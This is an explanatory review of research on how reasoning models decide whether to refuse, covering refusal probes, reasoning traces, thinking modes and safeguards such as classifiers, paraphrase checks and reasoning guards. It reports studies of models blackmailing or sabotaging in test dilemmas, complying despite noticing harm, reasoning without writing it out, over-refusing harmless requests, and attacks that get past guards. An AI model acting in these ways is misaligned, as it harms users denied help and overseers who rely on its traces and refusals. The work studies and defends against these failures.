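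An answer can be predictable before the model has settled on it. Anyone who knows the paint shop could predict that its chatbot will decline a question about a blocked drain, even if the chatbot reasons through the question every time. The probe may also have relied on the wording of the requests, as the probes in the *False Sense of Security* experiments did. Ri and colleagues' control rules out the first word of the trace as the source of the prediction, but it doesn't rule out the wording of the prompt.

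We need to interfere with the trace to learn more. Ri and colleagues wrote eight traces for each request, cut each one short, and drew eight final responses from the part that remained. If q is the share of those responses that refuse, the continuation variance is 4q(1 − q), averaged over the traces. It is 0 when all the responses agree and 1 when they split evenly:

| Refusals out of eight | q | 4q(1 − q) |
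|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.125 or 0.875 | 0.44 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |

If every response were a coin toss, the average would be 0.875, not 1, because eight tosses often split unevenly. When Ri and colleagues kept only the first fifth of the trace, the average was already below 0.2 in all four models, and it fell further as they kept more. An average of 0.2 would result if a little under half of the shortened traces each led to a seven-to-one split and the rest led to complete agreement.

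They conclude that the rest of the trace mostly completes a decision that the model has already made. That follows only if the model goes on thinking after the cut. If it has to answer immediately, low variance shows only that the first fifth is enough to settle the answer at that point, and the remaining four fifths might still have reversed it. For example, a model could refuse eight times out of eight after a fifth of the trace and comply eight times out of eight at the end, with zero variance at both points.

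### Most changes of mind change nothing

A more direct test is to examine the points where a trace appears to reverse a decision. The paint chatbot might write, "This is about a pipe, so I should decline," and then, "But the customer only wants to paint it." We can check whether the second sentence affects the chatbot's answer by stopping the trace before that sentence, then after it, and comparing the answers.

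Ri and colleagues did this for 500 requests, half harmful and half benign, and collected 100 answers from each stopping point. Other models labeled the sentences that leaned toward refusing or complying. Depending on the model, 15% to 34% of traces switched at least once between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward compliance. Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the answer, and about 74% happened when at least 95% of the answers already agreed.

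The other switches look like real deliberation. When a switch had a significant effect, it moved the answer in the direction the text suggested 87% to 98% of the time. But these switches are rare. Olmo-3 made one in roughly every five traces, and GPT-OSS-20B made one in every eleven.

Rarely changing course is not necessarily a fault, since many requests are plainly harmful or plainly harmless. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, are more critical, calling the reasoning of current open models a "rubber stamp" for the final decision. They base this partly on results from 1,000 harmful prompts. The models' reasoning about most of these prompts stayed safe throughout, which is hard to count against them. As Kim and Kumar acknowledge, the prompts were harmful, not ambiguous, and a model that recognizes a harmful request has little reason to deliberate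 further. But when the reasoning did become harmful, the answer tended to become harmful too. This finding is more worrying because it suggests that models are bad at recovering from mistakes in their reasoning.

### Does switching thinking on make models safer?

Many open models can answer with or without a reasoning trace. Ri and colleagues compared the two modes by drawing 32 answers per request in each and recording whether most were refusals. Between 70% and 97% of requests got the same majority decision in both modes. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3 and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both harmful and benign requests, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. No model improved on both kinds of request. Making the models think longer than usual did not help either.

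*When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar change in four Qwen3 models. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful response.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% | 23.1% |

Thinking also raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on math problems from 15% to 43%, so it did not impair the model in general. But this comparison covers only harmful requests. If thinking also made the Qwen3 models answer more harmless requests, as it did for Qwen3-8B in Ri and colleagues' tests, part of the rise in harmful answers comes from the models refusing less readily overall.

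A model can get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones even if it makes more errors of one kind. Suppose that a model without thinking refuses 80% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones, and that thinking lowers these rates to 75% and 10%. The model now answers more harmful requests, but its discrimination, measured by d′, rises from 1.4 to 2.0 because thinking corrects many more mistakes than it adds. Ri and colleagues' result therefore rules out a reduction in both kinds of error, but not better discrimination.

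All these results come from fairly small open models released in 2025. Ri and colleagues caution that much larger models may behave differently. Even among the four models they tested, thinking increased refusals for some and reduced them for others.

### The same request, five different traces

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, concluded that the trace does affect whether a model refuses, which at first seems to contradict Ri and colleagues' conclusion. They gave four open models 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and others borderline. For each prompt, a model wrote five traces and then five answers from each trace, for 25 answers in all.

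If the prompt alone determined the decision, all five traces would lead to the same outcome. Suppose instead that three traces each lead to five refusals and the other two each lead to five full answers. On a scale from 0 for refusing to 1 for complying fully, the 25 scores have a standard deviation of 0.49, but the five scores from any one trace have a standard deviation of 0, so all the variation comes from which trace the model wrote.

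Many prompts showed some of this pattern in every model. In GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation fell to 0.003 on average once the reasoning trace was held fixed, so a finished trace almost completely determined the answer. But the model also refused so often that its outcomes varied little to begin with.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked for the point in the trace at which the outcome became fixed. For each of two models, they chose 32 prompts for which different traces led to different outcomes. They kept the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on. At each length, the model wrote the rest of the trace and a new answer ten times. This avoids the difficulty with continuation variance, because the model could still reconsider before answering.

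For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often settled the outcome. First sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to consistently opposite decisions, and these sentences had broadly similar effects on another model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually. It is also the only one of the four models that its developer trained with deliberative alignment. That training may explain the difference, but the models also differ in many other ways.

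An opening sentence that only restates the request hardly counts as deliberation, even if it determines what happens next, because the model has not weighed anything yet. It has started one of two familiar kinds of text and then continues it. GPT-OSS-20B's gradual change looks more like deliberation, but it could also come from small accidents of wording that add up over a long trace.

### How both results can be true

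If a model received 100 requests, its reading of the request would determine its decision on 90 of them, and that decision would be the same every time. For the other ten, the first sentence of the reasoning trace would determine the decision, which could differ from run to run.

A probe that reads the activations before the trace could predict the 90 settled requests correctly and guess half of the ten open ones, for an accuracy of 95%. After a fifth of the trace, the model has already written the first sentence, which decides the open requests, so continuation variance is zero for all 100. Ri and colleagues found a less extreme version of both results. Different traces for the same open request still lead to different outcomes, and fixing the trace removes the difference, as Yamaguchi and colleagues found.

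The actual results are less clear-cut, but both findings can be true. Ri and colleagues' probe was wrong 12% to 24% of the time, and some of those errors may have occurred on requests whose outcome was still open. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied timing only on requests they had selected because the outcome was open. GPT-OSS-20B can therefore settle most requests early and still take a long time to settle a few difficult ones.

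None of these experiments compared plain and difficult wordings of the same request. They indicate how much deliberation hard wording could displace, which appears to be very little for most requests. If hard wording changes a model's decision on one of those requests, it probably does so while the model is reading, as the layer-skipping experiments also suggested. Lost deliberation is a more plausible explanation for the minority of requests where the decision depends on the reasoning trace, especially in a model such as GPT-OSS-20B.

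Tangled wording could also make a model uncertain about a request that it would settle immediately if the wording were plain. Its decision would then depend more on the reasoning trace, and could get better or worse depending on what the model wrote there.

### Where recognized harm gets lost

A model can also note in its trace that a request is harmful and then comply. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, used a probe to estimate, at each token, how likely a model was to refuse. In several models with poor safety records, the estimate rose as the model read and reasoned about a harmful request, then stayed about as high as in safer models. It dropped abruptly at the last few tokens of the trace, the fixed markers that close the reasoning and open the answer. Yin and colleagues call this the "refusal cliff". Safer models, including Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3's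 thinking version, showed little or no drop.

When the researchers ended the thinking early, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often. So, at least in these models, some of the thinking was making them less likely to refuse. Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so it seems to depend on a small part of the network.

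The high estimates during the trace may not mean that the model intended to refuse. Yin and colleagues trained the probe on the final tokens of ordinary refusals and ordinary answers. A trace that discusses why a request is dangerous resembles a refusal, so the probe might give it a high score for its subject alone. Ri and colleagues' data fit this reading. In their models, traces that ended in refusal were harder to distinguish from traces that ended in compliance in the middle than at the beginning or end, perhaps because the middle contains similar talk of harm in both cases.

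*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) reports a related result for medical requests, using a method that puts a model's internal processing into words. Concern about safety appeared while the model was still reading 11 of the 14 unsafe requests that it refused, and in none of 20 harmless ones. The same concern appeared for six other unsafe requests that the model complied with, but nothing resembling a decision to refuse followed. Six cases are very few, but they fit the unused-signal explanation.

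Yan and colleagues instead studied the reasoning that precedes harmful answers and noticed habits that save effort, such as looking for easy confirmation of a first idea, relying on familiar options, or carrying out only part of an instruction. Models steered toward these habits gave harmful responses about 10 percentage points more often than models steered away from them. In ordinary traces, the models often focused on how to do the task well and neglected whether to do it.

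Training can instill the same habits. Yan and colleagues trained eight models on solutions to school math problems. One version of the solutions contained the effort-saving habits, and another of similar length had them edited out. Training on the first version made all eight models give harmful responses more often, by an average of about 15 points, while training on the second made five of the eight give them less often. Neither version mentioned anything harmful, so the style of reasoning had carried over from math to decisions about harm.

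This suggests that the amount of thinking matters less than what the model does with it. Meyer and colleagues similarly suspected that people who read a hard font might spend their extra seconds justifying their first answer. Yan and colleagues suspect that difficult problems encourage such habits, since harder math training raised harmful responses more, on average, than easier math training did. They did not test whether difficult wording has the same effect.

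### Rewarding traces that correct mistakes

Ri and colleagues tested nine published methods meant to make reasoning models think harder about safety. Three of them insert reminders or pauses for reflection while the model is thinking. These mostly lowered harmful compliance but increased over-refusal, and the models changed their decisions less often. With reminders, Phi-4-Reasoning refused about 67% of harmful requests but also more than 70% of benign ones.

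Ri and colleagues conclude that the other six methods, which train the model, also generally trade one kind of error for the other. We calculated d′ and c from their figures, and the pattern is more complicated. The table shows the results for RAPO, a method that rewards traces for including more safety analysis when the request is riskier.

| Model | Harmful refused | Benign refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
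| Qwen3-8B | 13% → 65% | 6% → 35% | 0.43 → 0.78 | 1.34 → 0.00 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 29% → 82% | 21% → 50% | 0.26 → 0.93 | 0.67 → −0.46 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 53% → 45% | 39% → 53% | 0.36 → −0.22 | 0.11 → 0.03 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74% → 56% | 45% → 68% | 0.76 → −0.30 | −0.25 → −0.30 |

The values of d′ are low even before training because Ri and colleagues chose difficult harmful requests, and benign ones that test over-refusal. After RAPO training, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3 refused far more requests of both kinds, but they also seem to have become better at telling harmful requests from benign ones. Their thresholds changed so much that some of that gain could come from the assumption that the two curves have equal spread. Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B became so much worse at telling the two kinds apart that they refused benign requests more often than harmful ones. Their thresholds hardly moved,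 so a change in general caution can't explain the decline.

A method that seems to encourage deliberation can therefore improve one model's judgment and damage another's. Developers would do better to reward traces for correcting the model's decisions. If a model refuses a harmless request 60% of the time without a trace and 10% of the time with one, the trace should earn credit for removing 50 points of error. If a trace raises refusals of a harmful request from 60% to 95%, it should earn credit for 35 points. A trace that simply makes the model refuse more would gain credit on harmful requests and lose it on harmless ones.

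The main risk is that a model could earn more reward by making worse decisions without a trace, since that leaves more for the trace to correct. Developers would have to reward the accuracy of the final answer as well, and check that the model's decisions without a trace had not become worse. They would also need many borderline requests in training, because a trace can't improve a decision that is already right.

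Kim and Kumar have tried a different way of making the trace matter. On harmful prompts, they reward the trace for exploring unsafe interpretations, up to a limit, and reward the final answer for being safe. On harmless prompts, they reward helpfulness. When they first combined the rewards over the whole response, the reasoning kept getting more harmful and the model became less helpful on harmless prompts. Rewarding the trace and the answer separately solved this. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model balanced safety against over-refusal better than the other open models of its class and size that they tested.

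The results are promising, but this training only has models practice moving from harmful reasoning to a safe answer. It doesn't directly reward a model for realizing that it can help with a harmless request it first found suspicious. It also deliberately produces reasoning traces with harmful content, which is a problem wherever users can read them.

### Training on reasons as well as cases

Developers can also change what the training examples teach. *Refuse without Refusal* compared safety training on three kinds of response: a statement of refusal, an explanation of the problem with the request, or both. In all four model families tested, models trained only on explanations answered substantially more harmless requests that sounded harmful, and still rarely complied with harmful ones. The usual statement of refusal may teach a model to refuse whatever resembles the training examples,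 while the explanation gives it a reason it can check against a new request.

In a different setting, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared training examples with and without explanations in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in similar dilemmas lowered misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the model's values and the reasons for its actions, the rate fell to about 3%.

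The most efficient training material was a set of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. Although these conversations did not resemble the test, Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement with 3 million tokens of them as with about 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test. The model also did better on a broader audit of its behavior. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. Without a final step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, the misconduct rate was 19%.

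"Reasoning" in these examples means the explanation that the user sees, because extended thinking was turned off in the training material. The experiments therefore show that learning reasons can improve a model's conduct, but not that it makes the model deliberate more in its trace. The model may just have acquired better first reactions. For most purposes that would be just as good, and it might even be safer if hard wording interferes with deliberation, because the model's conduct would depend less on deliberation.

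How far such lessons carry over is uncertain. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cautions that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Unusually tangled or technical requests could easily fall outside those contexts, so models trained on reasons would need to be tested on such requests too.

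Traces may also become a worse guide to what a model considers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Such a model may take the harm in a request into account even if its trace doesn't mention it, and a reward for good traces would not apply to its unwritten reasoning.

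## Which defences follow from which explanation?

A safeguard helps only if it addresses the failure that occurred. If the paint shop's chatbot answered the question about the dripping tap because it misread a tangled sentence, rewording the question plainly might be enough to make it decline. If it understood the question and answered anyway, rewording would probably change little. The table lists the safeguards that each explanation supports.

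| Why the chatbot answered | Safeguards that fit |
|---|---|
| It misread the request | Restating the request plainly; asking the customer what they mean |
| It relied on surface cues | Comparing verdicts on several paraphrases; training on more varied wording |
| It detected the problem but did not act on it | A separate classifier that reads the chatbot's activations or its answer |
| It ran out of deliberation | Sending difficult requests for a second look |

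Few tests of these safeguards compare plain and difficult versions of the same request. Most measure how well a safeguard works in general and how much wrongful refusal, delay or loss of meaning it causes.

### Restating the request

To use restatement, a developer has a model rewrite the request in plain words without answering it. A judge, which can be the same model or another one, then reads the plain version next to the original. If the judge allows the request, the chatbot answers the original. Here is a harmless request with two possible restatements:

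- Original: "The primer which the tenant who left in May kept in the cupboard that my toddler can now open, and which is oil-based, so the bin collectors refused it, needs to go somewhere this week, but where?"
- Faithful: "Where can I take leftover oil-based primer this week? The bin collectors refused it, and my toddler can open the cupboard it is in."
- Careless: "How do I get rid of old paint?"

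Both versions leave out the tenant, who doesn't affect the answer, but the careless one also drops the kind of paint, the collectors' refusal, the deadline and the child. Given the careless version, a chatbot might reply that old paint can go in the household bin once it has dried, which is common advice for water-based paint but wrong for this primer. A restatement can also make a request sound worse. "How can I dump a flammable chemical that the authorities won't accept?" has some basis in the original, but a judge could easily mistake it for a plan to break the law.

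Restating the input in plain words makes sense under the surface-cue explanation as well as the misreading one, because plain wording is probably closer to the examples in safety training. The best evidence for restatement comes from Khullar and colleagues, who recovered most or all of the accuracy lost on health messages in Latin letters by converting them into their native script. That conversion kept every word, but a summary can lose facts, as the medical students' changed recommendations suggested.

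Translation into English has been less successful. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested when four commercial models would choose to use a tool. They did so for 39.1% of requests written in English and for 42.1% to 50.0% of requests translated into English, depending on the original language. The share of requests that led to both a tool call and a harmful result was also higher for translations, at 22.7% to 29.5% compared with 17.7%. The models judged only the translation, so we don't know whether judging the original as well would have removed the difference.

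A restatement meant for judging must also preserve anything harmful in the request. In *SHARD* (2026), a model instead assumes that the user means well and changes the problematic wording while keeping the underlying need. That may be a good way to find a safe answer, but a judge that saw only the rewritten request could miss the harm in the original.

### Do the verdicts agree?

A developer can instead produce several paraphrases of a request, judge each one and compare the verdicts. Suppose a judge refuses 70% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, and that its mistakes on different paraphrases are independent. With five versions of each request, the result depends on the rule for combining verdicts:

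| Rule | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|
| Judge one version | 70% | 2% |
| Refuse if any of five verdicts is a refusal | 99.8% | 9.6% |
| Refuse if at least three are | 83.7% | Less than 0.01% |

Real gains would be smaller because the mistakes are not independent. If a judge refuses "How do I kill a computer process?" because of the word "kill", paraphrases that keep the word will probably get the same verdict. Comparing paraphrases helps only if the mistake depends on the wording and the paraphrases vary the feature that causes it. Llama's refusals of questions with a formal introduction barely changed when Kucherenko and colleagues paraphrased the introduction in a similar style.

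In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) measured how often six guard models, which are classifiers that check text for safety, changed their verdict when a chatbot's answer was paraphrased. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, which counts as unsafe. At least one paraphrase reversed the verdict for less than 1% of the answers that a guard confidently rated safe, but for 36% to 75% of those it confidently rated unsafe. Round results such as 75.00% and 60.00% suggest that there were few answers in the second group.

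They then trained the guards to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score. Training toward the average score made verdicts more consistent but less accurate, because it pushed scores toward "safe". A target that accounted for outliers worked better. If a few paraphrases scored much safer than the rest, the guard learned a score close to the rest. This reduced reversals by about 58% on average and slightly improved accuracy for five of the six guards.

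The training carried over only partly to unfamiliar styles such as legalese and Shakespearean English. After training, paraphrases in these styles reversed fewer "unsafe" verdicts from the larger Llama Guard and Granite Guardian models. But the share of confidently safe answers with at least one reversed verdict rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for Llama Guard and from 18.9% to 26.9% for Granite Guardian, so a lawyer might get more false alarms than before.

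### Classifiers that read the request, the answer or both

A separate classifier can block a harmful answer even if the chatbot detects the harm but fails to act on it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the company's first system of this kind. Anthropic generated artificial examples from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed, and used them to train one classifier to check users' inputs and another to check the chatbot's outputs.

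According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first system cut the success rate of attacks in automated tests from 86% to 4.4%. It increased compute use by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, though the increase in refusals was small enough to be due to chance.

The 2026 successor judges the request and the answer together, and does so in stages:

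1. A probe reads the chatbot's activations during every conversation.
2. If the probe finds something suspicious, a larger classifier reads both sides of the conversation.
3. The system combines the classifier's verdict with the probe's and decides whether to block the answer.

The probe directly addresses the problem of an unused signal, because it acts on information in the chatbot's activations that might not affect the chatbot's reply. Wang and colleagues showed that probes can react to phrasing instead of harm, which is a good reason to limit this one to triggering a closer look.

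Staging also saves money. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate version whose first classifier cost about a third as much to run as its second. The first classifier checked every conversation and passed about 10% to the second, so the total was about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the cost of running the second on everything. With the probe, the added computing cost fell to about 1%, and the system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

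The evidence that reading requests and answers together catches more attacks is weaker. Human testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to a system that classified them separately, and two in 226,000 queries to one that read them together. At the first system's rate, we would expect about four in 226,000 queries, so the difference could be chance. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts against the final system.

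### What does judging the answer solve?

Chatbots usually reply in clear prose even when the request is messy, so judging the answer avoids much of the difficulty of reading the request. If the chatbot understood a harmful request and helped, the help should be visible in the answer, and if it misunderstood and wrote something useless, there may be nothing to block.

Some of the best evidence comes from *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, in which Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards that check each action an AI agent proposes before it happens. They changed the wording of the user's request but kept the proposed action and the agent's earlier steps the same. English rewordings, including typing errors and wordy politeness, had little effect. For general-purpose guards, verdicts changed at most 1.4 percentage points more often than after a trivial change in spacing.

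Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the strongest guards, gave the same verdicts with and without the user's request, catching 97.7% of unsafe actions and blocking 1.2% of safe ones. The request's wording can't affect a guard that doesn't receive it, but that guard also can't check whether an action is what the user asked for. In this test, the agent's own notes often repeated the request, so the guard could work without it.

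Some answers can't be judged without seeing the request. "Yes, any time after six" could be a reply to almost anything, so the newer classifiers check the request and the answer together. An output check also doesn't help when the chatbot has refused a harmless request, because it can only block answers.

Checking plans instead of inputs can also increase false alarms. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guards for agents that act in physical surroundings, such as household robots. Llama Guard wrongly stopped 2.68% of safe tasks when it checked the instruction and 18.39% when it checked the agent's plan. Nearly all the guards slowed the agents down, and the slowest made safe tasks take about 20 times as long.

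### Safeguards that reason over a written policy

If the main problem is that the model deliberates less, a separate model can do the deliberating. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes open models that take a written policy and a piece of text, reason about whether the text breaks the policy, and return a verdict with their reasoning. Developers can change the policy without retraining the model, for example by adding a rule that difficult wording is not evidence of harm.

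Safeguard models that reason are promising but far from reliable. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model labeled 46.3% of test items correctly, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from. The test was strict, since an item counted only if the model was right about every policy at once. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. A reasoning safeguard also has to read the same disfluent or overloaded text, and the tests did not measure how much that affects it.

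Reasoning also takes time and computing power. *LPG* (2026) reports that guards with strong accuracy are three to four times slower than guards that do not reason. OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing on safety reasoning in some launches. It often uses small classifiers to decide what the reasoning model should read, and sometimes lets the reasoning model check an answer after the user has started to see it.

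### Varied wording and better reasons in training

If the surface-cue explanation is right, one defence would be to change the training data. Adding elaborate harmful requests could help a model recognize harm in unusual wording, but it could also teach the model to refuse anything elaborate, so the data also needs harmless examples in each style.

Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built the training data for a safety classifier in this way in *WILDGUARD*. They included 15,778 harmful and 15,750 harmless requests rewritten in the indirect styles people use to get past safeguards, so style alone is almost no help in identifying the harmful ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies the same principle to topics, pairing harmful examples with harmless ones that fall just short of being harmful.

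The replies in the training data also matter. In *Refuse without Refusal*, a September 2026 study, models over-refused less when they were trained on explanations without a refusal statement. The table shows how often one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, fully answered harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to blow up a balloon.

| Reply to harmful requests in training | Harmless questions answered |
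|---|---|
| Standard refusal, then explanation | 39% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 44% |
| One of 15 refusal styles, then explanation | 55% |
| Explanation, then standard refusal | 60% |
| Explanation only | 71% |
| Explanation that names the requested action | 80% |

Even a friendly opening caused many false refusals, so part of the problem is that a model easily learns to link a fixed opening with a risky-sounding word. The researchers tested this by adding refusal statements only to training replies to requests that contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. The rates for drugs and stealing did not change, and the rate for killing fell only from 82% to 80%. However, the rate for money fell from 60% to 42%.

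Training on explanations alone also seems to have made this model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. On one set of harmful requests, the model complied with 2% whether or not its training included refusal statements. With the results on the harmless questions above, this gives a d′ of 1.8 after training on the standard refusal and 2.6 after training on the explanation alone. On another set, removing the refusal statements raised compliance from 2% to 6% and d′ only to 2.1, so some of the fall in false refusals came from a higher threshold for refusing. The experiment used small models with 256 safety examples and did not vary how hard the requests were to read.

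### Should developers make models slow down?

If developers are going to change a request before a model judges it, they should make it easier to read. The original claim about hard fonts suggests the opposite, making the text harder so that the model thinks more. In replications, though, hard fonts made people slower but no better at the reflection problems. Scrambling text made models less accurate.

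More thinking has no better record as a general remedy. Several small open models answered harmful requests more often with thinking switched on, and longer thinking did not help. A second look may work better if it adds something new, such as a clearer version of the text, a written policy or a stronger model.

An instruction to reflect helped people with trick problems. The closest equivalent for models is a system prompt, and Gupta and Tanwisuth compared several. In all 13 models, the threshold was lower with prompts that stressed refusal (mean c = 0.30) than with prompts that stressed answering (mean c = 0.55). Prompts that told models to answer only when the evidence supported it gave a slightly lower d′ than prompts that stressed answering (2.25 compared with 2.46). So it is much easier to make a model more cautious with an instruction than to make it more discerning.

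### Flagging difficult text for a second look

Developers could use a difficulty score, such as the Extraneous Load Score, to choose which requests to restate plainly or send to a reasoning judge. A high score should not itself count against a request. Anthropic's staged system follows this principle because its first stage can flag many harmless requests without refusing them.

The delay would still fall on particular people. Suppose an ordinary check takes one second, a reasoning check takes four more, and the system flags one request in ten. The average wait rises only from 1 second to 1.4, but a flagged request takes five. If the flag responds to technical terms, a chemist will wait five seconds nearly every time.

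Refusing every flagged request would be much worse. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that complex wording appears in 40% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones. Refusing every complex request would then block about 500 harmless requests for each harmful one.

Perplexity, which measures how unlikely each token is according to a model, is a simple way to flag odd text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on Google's models, warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally score high and could cause many false alarms. The method is also meant for unreadable strings rather than tangled but meaningful sentences.

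### Who pays for suspicion?

Specialists already face some of these drawbacks. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested models on toxin and benign biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to work with 82.8% of the toxin sequences and 37.6% of the benign ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% and 6.6%, so it separated the two groups much better (a d′ of 2.2, compared with 1.3). Opus 4.8 would be far more useful to a biologist, though it refused somewhat fewer toxin sequences. In *ChemGuard-MS* (2026), Llama Guard restricted 34.1% of control requests about chemistry but only 26.0% of those in the risk group, so it did worse than chance at telling them apart.

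A low average rate of false refusals can hide a high rate in one group. If a system blocks only 0.05% of all conversations, but every blocked conversation comes from specialists in one field who write 0.1% of the total, those specialists lose half of theirs. Developers should therefore report false refusals separately for the people most likely to encounter them.

The clearest evidence about people who don't write in English comes from Demirkiran and Ernstberger's tests of agent guards. When the user's request was translated from English, several mid-sized guards blocked up to 5 percentage points more of the harmless actions, while the strongest guards barely changed. The increase was sometimes concentrated in a few requests. When the request "Please show me my unread emails" was in Amharic, one guard blocked 93% of the agent's steps, harmless and harmful combined, up from 36% in English.

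Scores based on wording can also disadvantage people who write English as a second language. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) tested AI-text detectors and found that, on average, they wrongly flagged 61% of samples by non-native writers, compared with 5% of essays by American eighth graders. The detectors flag predictable text, so simple vocabulary counted against the non-native writers. A filter for complex text might spare these writers but flag others for unusual spelling or grammar.

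Nonstandard wording does not always lead to more refusals. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), models evaded 28.6% of requests from users who said they were Black and 20.0% from users who said they were white. Writing in a dialect without stating an identity did not have this effect. A test for unfair refusals therefore has to vary both the identity users state and how they write.

People in distress may write at length, repeat themselves or use alarming words. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), people who had turned to chatbots for mental health support described refusals as frustrating and insulting, and some felt watched. These interviews show that a wrong refusal can hurt someone who came for help, but they don't measure how often refusals happen.

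### Asking before refusing

Those users wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before it refused. Mental health professionals in the same study also favored clarifying questions, though both groups saw trade-offs. A question is most useful when the request is ambiguous and one fact would settle it. The paint shop's chatbot could ask, "Is the leaking joint in a pipe?" The customer would have to send one more message, but a wrong refusal would leave them without an answer.

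Models can follow an instruction to ask for clarification. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, prompts that stressed clarification raised the share of replies asking for it from 32.3% to 47.4%. Mean d′ was slightly lower with these prompts (2.28) than with prompts that stressed answering (2.46), but their analysis counts a clarifying question as a failure to refuse, even if the model gave no help.

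Asking for clarification can't fix every failure. A model that has confidently misread a request won't ask, and one that asks about everything will exhaust people who write clearly. A chatbot also can't check whether the user's explanation is true, so it still has to judge the request after hearing it. How it declines also matters. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared five kinds of reply, from flat refusal to full help, and found that the kind of reply affected people's opinions far more than their reasons for asking did. One kind gave general information without actionable instructions, which a chatbot could offer while it waits for the user to explain.
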